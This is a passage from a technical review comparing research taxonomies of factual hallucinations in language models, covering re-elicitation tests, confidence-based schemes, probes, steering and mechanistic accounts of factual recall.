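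The full test used 30 paraphrases, three instructions that asked for an answer only, and five decoding settings, for a total of 450 conditions per question. To see how many paraphrases the test needs, Kim and colleagues compared labels from smaller sets with labels from all 30. They recommend ten as a default, because Cohen's kappa reached roughly 0.8 with about that many. The labels were also more stable than the answers. Across decoding settings, a Llama model's answers matched word for word only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

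A paraphrase could give the answer away by accident. To check for this, Kim and colleagues measured how much each paraphrase *V* changed the probability of the correct answer *A*:

Δ*I* = log P(*A* | *V*) − log P(*A* | *Q*).

The values centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so hints in the wording do not appear to explain the difference between them.

Luck is harder to exclude, because a single correct answer decides a question's label. If a model had an independent 1% chance of guessing correctly under each condition, it would get about 10% of questions right at least once after ten conditions, and 99% after 450. In practice, the proportions of the labels level off as paraphrases are added, so the conditions are clearly not independent in this way. Still, extra conditions can only lower the rate of confabulation, so Kim and colleagues treat that rate as an upper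 bound on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach.

### Which methods work on which errors

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQA benchmarks. They assigned the labels twice, first with the three answer-only instructions and then with a fourth instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows how the wrong answers divided among the labels and the average performance of the seven methods that estimate uncertainty.

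| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers, answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of wrong answers, "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, answer-only instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
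| Flagged errors corrected, "I don't know" invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

Adding one instruction that allowed the model not to answer reduced confabulations from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, with the same weights and questions. Most of the questions moved to the "expressed uncertainty" category, which requires only one admission of doubt across the repeated answers. In the few confabulations that remained, the model still asserted a wrong answer despite having permission not to answer.

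The types differ most clearly in how often methods can correct them. Methods corrected roughly 30% of semantic illusions but only 2 to 4% of confabulations, a large gap compared with the variation among methods. The detection figures are much less certain. Methods missed 50.4% of confabulations on average, but with a standard deviation of 33.5 points, so individual detectors performed very differently. The methods were best at flagging expressed uncertainty, so a benchmark that counts every wrong answer as a hallucination would credit them with catching errors that the model itself had already flagged.

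Results also depended on where a method gets its information. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, while the others corrected almost none. Among methods based on uncertainty, those that read hidden states were the best at detecting confabulations on average, and those that rely on the model's own statements of doubt were the worst. However, only four methods read hidden states and only two used statements of doubt, so one unusual method could shift either average considerably.

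Confabulations are defined by their resistance to fixing, so the finding that correction methods rarely fix them may seem circular. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, never the test conditions or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that involve no rewording. This shows that the labels predict something beyond the test itself, but not that there are two kinds of error. For half of the semantic illusions, Gemma was right on no more than about 17% of the paraphrases, and Llama on no more than about 13%. Many of these questions were thus only a little easier for the model than confabulations, and a smooth scale of difficulty, divided at zero correct paraphrases, would produce the same gap in correction rates. Researchers could test this by checking whether the success rate of corrections rises gradually with the share of correct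 paraphrases or jumps as soon as that share exceeds zero.

### Adding the model's confidence

Two models can repeat the same wrong answer while giving its words different probabilities. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) combines agreement between samples with token confidence, which is the probability the model assigns either to the words of its answer or to the answer being true. Crossing these two measures gives four regions, whose initials spell DECK.

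| | Answers differ between samples | Answers agree between samples |
|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | Drift | Entrenched |
| Low token confidence | Confabulation | Knotted |

"Confabulation" here means an error that changes from one sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, an error that persists. DECK is also not strictly a behavioural taxonomy, since it requires token probabilities as well as answers. Some companies provide these probabilities for models whose weights they keep private, so Chauhan could include GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash alongside the open model Llama-3-8B.

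The scheme is meant to predict which detectors will miss an error. A detector that compares samples should miss Entrenched and Knotted errors, because the answers agree. One that reads token probabilities should miss Entrenched and Drift errors, because the probabilities are high. Only a separate language model acting as a judge should catch an Entrenched error, provided that it does not make the same error. If "Caerleon" had high token probabilities, it would be Entrenched, and asking a different model would be a better check than sampling more answers from the same one.

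Answers in the Knotted region are consistent but low in confidence, which seems an odd combination. If a model gave an exact answer a probability of 10%, five samples at a temperature of 1 would all produce it only once in 100,000 attempts. An answer can still be both consistent and improbable if the model phrases it in many ways, or if "confidence" measures something other than the probability of sampling it. What counts as low confidence also depends on the cut-off, which Chauhan sets at the point that best separates right answers from wrong ones on each dataset. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the measure was the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true, and the cut-off was 0.996, so an answer the model rated 99% likely to be true counted as low in confidence.

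Chauhan tests the scheme with questions whose features suggest a particular region, drawing five samples for each. Questions about obscure subjects should lead to Confabulation, which was the largest region for all three models, with 38 to 50% of responses. Questions about well-known subjects should lead to Entrenched errors, and 53 to 87% of responses did fall in that region. But the test includes correct responses, as Chauhan acknowledges, and a correct answer about a well-known subject will naturally be confident and consistent. The test also had only 45 questions about well-known subjects, and the difference from questions of middling popularity was clear only for Llama-3-8B.

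Unanswerable questions were also expected to produce Entrenched errors, and between 62% and 72% of responses fell into that category. For GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, this result is weaker than it looks because the measure of agreement, exact text matching, gave every response a score of zero. The cut-off classed all of these responses as consistent, so only token confidence separated them. The grading is also doubtful because it accepted a response only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I don't know". A model that declined in other words would count as having made something up.

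The judge is a more independent test, since its verdict is not used to define the regions. When it disagrees with a detector about a wrong answer, the error should tend to lie in a region where that detector is expected to fail. For Llama-3-8B on questions about people and things of varying fame, 72% of the disagreements between the judge and the sample-comparing detector fell in the Entrenched and Knotted regions. For GPT-4o on the same questions, 70% fell in Confabulation, where the scheme predicts that both should succeed. The scheme explains well why comparing samples fails on repeated errors, but its more detailed predictions hold only for some models and datasets.

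### How sampling choices move the boundaries

The three schemes can give the same set of answers different labels. The table below shows how each scheme would label each set if the answers had been collected under that scheme's test conditions. The third row is a real case from *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, in which Mistral-7b-instruct named 22 different authors or pairs of authors for Frederick Forsyth's novel *The Kill List*, including the correct one once.

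| The 30 answers | Orgad and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Chauhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Caerleon" 29 times, "Blaenavon" once | C2 | Semantic illusion | Entrenched or Knotted |
| The same wrong answer every time | C1 | Confabulation | Entrenched or Knotted |
| 22 author answers, one of them correct | E2 | Semantic illusion | Drift or Confabulation |
| 30 different wrong answers | E1 | Confabulation | Drift or Confabulation |

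Kim and colleagues group the rows by whether the correct answer ever appears, and Chauhan groups them by whether the answers agree. Orgad and colleagues treat all four rows as separate categories. None of these groupings is wrong, but a finding about "confabulations" in one scheme cannot be applied to another.

Labels also depend on chance and on the number of samples. Suppose the true probability of "Blaenavon" is 1 in 30. It would appear at least once in about 64% of fresh sets of 30 answers, making the question C2. In the other 36%, the same question put to the same model would be C1. Similarly, a wrong answer with a true probability of one half would reach the threshold of 15 in about 57% of runs, and would count as consistently incorrect only in those runs.

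The sampling temperature affects which category an error falls into. To sample at temperature *T*, a model raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities before rescaling them. If the choice of town were a single step, odds of 29 to 1 in favour of "Caerleon" would become 841 to 1, and the chance that 15 samples all say "Caerleon" would rise from about 60% to 98%. A study that samples at 0.5, like that of Tan and colleagues, will therefore find more errors that look perfectly consistent than one that applies the same rule at 1.

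The cut-offs can change a response's category even when the answers stay the same. Chauhan reassigned all the responses using other rules for dividing high from low. When the cut-offs came from one part of the data and were applied to the rest, the largest region stayed the same in 11 of 12 comparisons, though the share of responses in a region moved by as much as 12.4 percentage points. A rule that maximised the F1 score placed every response in Confabulation for two of the four datasets, because most of the responses in those datasets were wrong and flagging everything gave the best F1. A study that reports the share of each error type should also report the temperature, the number of samples, the rule for deciding that two answers match, and the results under at least one other set of thresholds.

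With those details fixed, a model's behaviour can show whether comparing samples is likely to expose an error and whether a small change to the prompt could produce the right answer, even if the model's weights are private. But a model can give the right answer without knowing it. The single "Blaenavon" may be a fact that the model seldom retrieves or a lucky guess from a short list of Welsh towns, and further samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often it appears.

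## Categories based on what the model knows and how certain it is

How to fix a wrong answer depends on whether the model lacks the relevant fact or has stored it but failed to use it. If the fact is missing, someone has to supply it in the prompt or through further training. If the model has it, a different prompt or a change to the computation may be enough. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors this way. *HACK*, a 2025 paper with the same first author, adds a second axis for the model's certainty. Both papers use "hallucination" for any factually wrong answer.

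### Testing what a model knows

Models differ in the facts they have learned, so *HACK* uses a separate dataset for each one. The researchers put questions from two factual question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, to Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt included three worked examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The researchers classed a model as having the knowledge if all six answers were correct and as lacking it if none were. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between, and the later experiments excluded them.

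By this test, Llama had the knowledge to answer 66% of the TriviaQA questions and lacked it for 31%. On Natural Questions, it had the knowledge for 31% and lacked it for 64%.

The paper assigns the knowledge label entirely from the model's printed answers, although it presents its categories as based on the model's internal properties. Six correct answers are good evidence that a model can produce a fact, but six wrong ones are much weaker evidence that it can't. If the right answer had a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples contained it. In the Welsh example, where a temperature of 0.5 makes "Blaenavon" very rare, the test would almost always classify the knowledge as missing, while the re-elicitation test of Kim and colleagues could classify it as accessible.

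A more lenient test finds far more stored facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact and asked them to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as "encoded" if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts at either task. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage, two of which reversed the other two. For example, one question asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and its reverse asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

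Of 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 26–34% when answering directly. Smaller models lacked many of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Part of the gap between encoding and recall follows from the definitions, since a fact counts as "encoded" after one success out of two but as "known" only after four out of four. Even so, the results suggest that repeated wrong answers from a large model are poor evidence that the model hasn't encoded a fact.

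When reasoning-trained models were allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but no more than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reasoning let models correctly answer simple factual questions that they practically couldn't answer otherwise. HACK's knowledge test cuts answers off after five tokens, so models can't reason first.

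### Errors on questions the model can answer

Having found questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, the *HACK* researchers looked for harmless changes to the prompt that would make it fail. They wrote prompts of four kinds:

- Truthful prompts told the model to be accurate.
- Persona prompts adopted a manner of speaking, such as that of a hesitant person asking for help.
- "Alice-Bob" prompts described a student who only needed to pass a hard test, and contained deliberate typing errors.
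- Realistic prompts resembled ordinary requests or carefully written instructions, and human annotators judged them to be neutral.

The models now gave wrong answers to 3.7–6.4% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 7.1–13.9% of those in Natural Questions, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Asking for accuracy did not prevent these errors. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". On TriviaQA, Gemma got 3.97% of known questions wrong with the truthful prompts, almost as many as the 4.22% with the Alice-Bob prompts.

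These errors show that a model can fail to give an answer it gives reliably with other prompts. The added wording may not be the sole cause, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three. A broader limitation, acknowledged in the paper, is that errors induced for an experiment may differ from those in ordinary use.

Other evidence comes from a task in which the model has to tell a correct candidate from a plausible wrong one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested separately whether models knew the fact that supports the right candidate and the fact that rules out the other. It found that a configuration labelled "Claude-low" knew both facts for 76% of the questions but still answered 19% of those incorrectly. Such cases made up 61% of its errors, while ignorance of both facts accounted for at most 5.5%. In these cases the model failed to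 apply two facts together, which is harder than recalling one under a new prompt.

### What steering adds to the knowledge test

The *HACK* researchers wanted evidence that their two groups of errors differ inside the model, so they tried to correct both by steering. They averaged the hidden states at the last answer token over correct answers, did the same over wrong answers, and used the difference as a direction:

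new state = old state + α × (average for correct answers − average for wrong answers).

The number α sets the strength of the push. The researchers applied the push to 48 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They chose the heads whose states best separated right answers from wrong ones. For each model and kind of prompt, they took 1,000 errors despite knowledge, 1,000 errors without knowledge and 1,000 correct answers, and kept 20% for testing. They repeated every experiment with three random splits.

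Steering adds no outside facts, so the researchers expected it to work only where the model already had the knowledge. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of errors the model made despite having the knowledge, and the highest figure the paper reports overall is 22%. It corrected fewer than 8% of errors made without the knowledge. Steering corrected a larger share of the errors made despite knowledge in all three models and with all four kinds of prompt, which is good evidence that the knowledge test separates errors that respond differently to intervention.

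Steering is weaker evidence about which facts the model has stored. It failed to correct about four-fifths or more of the errors despite knowledge, although the model had answered every one of those questions correctly six times. Failed steering therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact. A general push towards truthful answers contains no information about the polar bear or Greenland, so there is no reason to expect it to retrieve every stored fact.

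The comparison also favours errors despite knowledge in two ways. First, the model answers these questions correctly under a slightly different prompt, so the right answers probably already rank near the top and need only a small push. Second, the two groups were steered in different directions. The direction for errors despite knowledge contrasts right and wrong answers to questions the model knows. The direction for the other group contrasts known questions with unknown ones, and may mostly capture how familiar a question is. The result would be easier to interpret if both groups were tested with the same direction and with a random push of equal size.

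### Models that share a fact can fail on different questions

The three models tested in *HACK* knew the answers to many of the same questions, but the ones they got wrong despite knowing the answer were mostly different. *HACK* measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. For the questions that two models knew, the similarity was around 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. For errors on questions that both models knew, it was only 0.09–0.16.

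The paper describes the denominator of the second figure as all questions that both models know. Errors on known questions are too rare for that denominator to give 0.09 on TriviaQA, so the calculation presumably uses questions on which at least one model erred. In that case, two models that each failed on a random 10% of the questions would have a similarity of about 0.05. The real overlap is higher, so some questions are probably error-prone for more than one model, but most errors are specific to one model.

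A single model's errors also vary with the prompt, with a similarity of 0.29–0.47 between different kinds of prompt. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from this instability, though the errors of two models still overlap much less than those of one model under two kinds of prompt.

Probes transferred across prompts better than the lists of errors did. A probe trained to recognise Llama's errors under one kind of TriviaQA prompt lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy under another. The researchers infer that the errors share a mechanism. But a general signal of correctness would transfer too, so the result doesn't isolate a mechanism specific to errors the model makes despite knowing the answer. It suggests that researchers can train a detector for one model on several kinds of prompt, whereas a list of another model's errors would include many questions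 that this model gets right.

### Adding certainty

Dividing errors by certainty as well as knowledge gives the four categories in *HACK*.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers measured certainty in three ways. They used the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and the semantic entropy of sampled answers. For each measure they chose the cut-off *t* that minimised

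(errors with certainty above *t*) + (correct answers with certainty below *t*).

This step used equal numbers of errors and correct answers, which made it harder for an error to count as certain. Errors are rare in the natural mix, so a cut-off based on it would mainly have avoided rejecting correct answers and would have labelled more errors as certain.

Even with this stricter cut-off, between 9% and 43% of errors despite knowledge were made with certainty. On Natural Questions, Mistral knew about 31% of the answers, answered roughly 9% of those questions incorrectly under realistic prompts, and was certain, by first-token probability, in about 40% of those errors. Certainty misalignment therefore affected about 1% of all questions. These errors were few, but they are worrying because they cannot be detected from the model's confidence.

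The number of errors in the category depends on how certainty is measured. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the share was 40% with first-token probability and 42% with the gap between tokens, but 20% with semantic entropy. The scores are continuous, so an error just above the cut-off may be the same kind of error as one just below it. High-certainty errors appeared over a range of cut-offs, so they don't depend on a particular value, but the boundary between "hesitation" and "certainty misalignment" does.

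High-certainty errors were also more stable across prompts than other errors. On Natural Questions, with first-token probability as the measure, the similarity between the high-certainty errors under two realistic prompts averaged 26–41% for the six models tested, compared with 5–14% for random groups of errors of the same size. This rules out mere noise, but it doesn't establish that high-certainty errors are a separate kind of error. A model that is confident about a question under one prompt will often be confident about it under a similar one, so selecting for confidence would pick out many of the same questions under both prompts.

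The researchers next asked how well standard methods for avoiding errors cope with these cases. They scored each method by the share of certain errors that it caught or corrected, and averaged the results over the six models:

- Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low worked well on errors in general but much worse on certain errors.
- Prompts that ask the model to reflect, or otherwise encourage truthful answers, did worst.
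- Probes of hidden states did better, with only a small drop on certain errors.
- A probe whose training data contained 65% certain errors did best, beating the existing methods by 1–5%.

The result for the certainty-based methods was almost inevitable, since the researchers had selected these errors for their high certainty. The probes' steady performance is more informative. It suggests that hidden states contain some information about correctness that the certainty scores miss, which is consistent with what Tan and colleagues found for repeated errors. The small gain from extra training suggests that the category, though useful for testing, has not yet led to a much better fix.

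### Choosing the right answer from a list

Another way to look for knowledge that a model doesn't use is to have a probe choose among several of the model's answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question, scored each with their error-detecting probe, and kept the highest-scoring one. They compared the accuracy of this method with that of greedy decoding, a random choice from the 30, and a majority vote.

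Overall accuracy rose on all three tasks tested, TriviaQA, Winobias and arithmetic. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the gain was minimal on TriviaQA questions that the model mostly answered correctly, but it reached 30–40 points in some cases where the model was mostly wrong, had two competing answers, or gave many different ones. The paper labels the last group E1, but the label should presumably be E2, because the paper defines E1 questions as those that never produce a correct answer, which would leave no correct answer to choose.

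The definitions of the types make large gains easier. In the Welsh example, a majority vote always returns "Caerleon", so another method cannot do worse. Still, the experiment gives stronger evidence than ordinary error detection, because a detector that works across many questions can succeed by recognising hard ones. When all 30 candidates answer the same question, its difficulty is constant, so the probe has to distinguish "Caerleon" from "Blaenavon".

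Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition of knowledge. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

A *K* of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The scores can come from information available to an outside observer, such as the probability that the model produces the answer or the probability that it will call the answer true, or from a probe of the model's hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge when the probe's average *K* is clearly higher than that of any of the outside scores.

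The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, added the reference answer if it had not appeared, and had a language model judge the collected answers. The probe beat the best outside score for every model and kind of question, with an average relative advantage of 40%. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies greatly even among models of similar size.

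One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. The probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of calling it true ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. The answer the probe scored highest, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

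For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the missing reference answer above every wrong candidate. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to give that answer a probability below 0.01. HACK's test would classify the knowledge behind these answers as missing, though *HACK* acknowledges that models can encode facts they consistently fail to produce.

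Ranking an answer first may not amount to knowing it. The probe learns from about 2,000 labelled questions, while the outside scores receive no training, so some of the probe's advantage may come from learning how correct answers to these kinds of question tend to look. However, the design works against a simple bias towards likely answers. The correct answers in the training data were the model's own greedy responses, and a probe that had learned only this bias would have rejected the answers the model never produced.

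Calderon and colleagues suggest instead that knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states may just need a prompt closer to the text where the model learned the fact. For example, the model might readily produce "Volvo Buses" after the right passage. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so their results can't rule this out. Under both interpretations the model has stored the fact, but they differ on whether any prompt can bring it out.

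Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answers that the models had failed to produce raised it to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answers. The gains of 30–40 points in Orgad and colleagues' study apply only to selected types of error, and a probe has much less room to help on most questions.

### Reading an answer before the model chooses another

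Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, test whether the correct answer's first token can be decoded from a model's middle layers and whether the final layer ranks that token first, rather than asking what the model knows. They tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each from PopQA, a collection of questions about people and things of varying fame. To count as decodable, the correct token had to outscore up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces.

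The study used three methods to read the models' middle layers. The first applies the model's own output step early, the second corrects that step for the differences between layers, and the third is a trained probe. Depending on the model, the right token was readable in 23–42% of errors with the first method, 33–43% with the second and 27–31% with the third. A probe trained on random labels flagged 10–15%. But the methods often picked out different errors, and all three agreed on only 10–16%. Changing the method would therefore move many errors into or out of a category for "errors where the model has the answer".

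Ruscio and Thompson then examined how far the right token fell short. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, before converting scores into probabilities. The margin is

*M* = logit of the right token − highest logit of any other token,

leaving out tokens such as punctuation. The model chooses the right token when *M* is positive. In failed cases, the researchers raised the final hidden state's support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. This put the right token first in 83–92% of errors, compared with at most 0.6% for a random change of the same size.

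This success rate is far higher than HACK's, but the edit uses the correct answer to decide where to push. It would often work even if the model had never learned the fact, so it can't test whether the model knows it. HACK's steering, by contrast, may fail on a fact that the model has stored. Ruscio and Thompson also used the first reading method to pair readable errors with unreadable ones that had similar margins. The readable errors were corrected less often in all eight models, though the difference was clear in only five.

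More direct evidence of usable knowledge came from pairs of prompts that put the same question in different formats, only one of which got a correct answer. Copying the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, produced the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying from a successful prompt about a different question did so in at most 12%. There were only 18 to 45 pairs per model, but the comparison shows that the successful prompt had activated something specific to the fact. The method can't be used on questions the model gets wrong with every prompt, where it is least clear whether the knowledge is missing.

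A correct first token often did not lead to a correct answer. When the models continued writing after the edit to the final state, only 31–38% of the errors became fully correct answers. Many names begin with the same token, and the edit does not directly control the tokens after the first.

The paper's history shows how easily such categories can change. An earlier version divided models into those that gave the right answer too little support and those that gave a competing answer too much. Ruscio and Thompson later found that their code had processed the final hidden state twice. In the corrected version, the edit worked on 91% of errors in Qwen2.5-3B, where it had previously seemed to have almost no effect. They withdrew the division. They had also changed the prompts and the set of errors, so the coding mistake may not explain the whole difference.

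## Categories based on the computation behind the answer

Researchers need to know how a model recalls a fact correctly before they can classify errors by the computation that produced them. The usual starting point is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied two early models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

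### The stages of factual recall

Each layer of a model combines attention with a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it typically goes through three stages:

1. Enrichment: MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject, Beats Music, to the hidden state of its last token.
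2. Propagation: attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Extraction: in the upper layers, attention at the last token uses the relation to select "Apple" from the subject's enriched hidden state.

Enrichment happens before the model has processed the relation, so the subject's hidden state contains many facts that aren't needed to answer the question. For "Iron Man", the words most strongly represented in GPT-2's hidden state included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". When Geva and colleagues switched off ten consecutive early MLPs, the share of such related words fell by about 88%. Switching off attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

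The study identified the other two stages with attention knockout, a method it introduced. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

This account is incomplete because Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers, and in GPT-2 they saw attention extract the answer for only about 68% of prompts. Knockout can also miss information that moved between tokens before the blocked layers, so Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time.

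*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that extraction is less selective than the three stages suggest. In Pythia-2.8b, an open model, several attention heads add support for different answers, and the model gives the answer with the largest total. "Relation heads" support many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the subject. "Subject heads" support the same facts about a subject whatever the question. One still promotes "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from.

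Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten candidates, so their work isn't a study of errors. But it suggests how one kind of error could arise. If a subject head strongly supports something that is true of the subject but doesn't answer the question, and the support for the right answer is weak, the model could give the irrelevant fact as its answer.

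### Sorting errors by the stage that failed

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy on these stages. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts to Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and looked for the right answer in the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they called the error an extraction hallucination, because the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment hallucination.

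| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment hallucinations | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction hallucinations | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The top 1% is a generous standard. Llama-2 has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the right answer passes if it ranks among the top 320 tokens in any one layer. If the rankings were random and independent between layers, an arbitrary token would pass about 28% of the time. Real rankings are neither random nor independent, but some extraction hallucinations may still be cases where the model hadn't retrieved the answer in any useful sense.

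A causal intervention supports the division. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's tokens until the model preferred the right answer, then copied single hidden states between the noisy and the original run to find which ones mattered. The important states came mostly from early MLPs at the subject for enrichment hallucinations, and mostly from late attention at the end of the prompt for extraction hallucinations. Extraction hallucinations were also easier to disturb, as 55% of the noise samples made the model prefer the right answer, compared with 14% for enrichment hallucinations.

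Other claims about the two types are less well supported. The paper says that models are less certain when they make enrichment hallucinations, but its table gives these errors a slightly lower average uncertainty, 4.54 against 4.76. It also attributes extraction hallucinations to the subject being more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. But the table shows this pattern for both types, and the ratio between the two associations is larger for enrichment hallucinations.

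Yu and colleagues then designed a training method that strengthens the right answer in the MLPs and suppresses the wrong one in attention. On reworded versions of questions that Llama-2 had got wrong, the method reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that knowing the stages of recall can help fix errors, but not that the two types of error need different fixes, because the method applies both corrections to every error.

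### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues divide errors by whether the wrong answer depends on the subject. The knowledge axis in *HACK* instead concerns whether the model has the right answer.

Their example starts from the strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago in the training text. The model can use this link to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". They count the first completion as correct, but both are wrong. Obama was born in Honolulu and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught law in Chicago, so replacing "studied" with "taught law" fixes the example, which then shows the same association producing both a correct and an incorrect answer.

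They contrast this with the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which the model completes with "Portland" although it has no information about Brenda Johnston. Portland fits the prompt because it is a city, but nothing connects it with her. They call the false Obama answer an associated hallucination and the Portland answer an unassociated hallucination.

To assign these labels, Cheang and colleagues block attention from the subject's tokens and measure how much the model's output changes. The output is a probability for every possible next token, so they need a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. They use Jensen–Shannon divergence. For an original distribution *P* and a distribution *Q* after blocking, let *M* be the average of the two. Then

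JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum, over all tokens *x*, of *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *M*(*x*)]. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common.

Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 before blocking and 0.1 after it. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.53. If "Portland" falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the divergence is only 0.01. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

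The threshold is the average divergence for the model's correct answers. A wrong answer with a divergence above this threshold is an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer is an unassociated one. Correct answers form a third group, factual associations, regardless of how much they depend on the subject.

Cheang and colleagues applied this procedure to 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The examples about cities therefore do not come from their data. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. About 16% of its errors were associated, compared with 14% for Mistral-7B.

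### Errors that resemble correct answers

The division matters in practice because the two kinds of error differ in how well detectors catch them. Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to distinguish each kind from correct answers, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers for training and 200 of each for testing. They also tested two simple signals that need no access to hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

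| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

No signal reliably detected associated hallucinations, although all of them detected unassociated ones well. Comparing five sampled answers to the same prompt gave a similar gap, with scores of 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for unassociated ones. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds can hide this weakness, because most of the errors in such data are unassociated.

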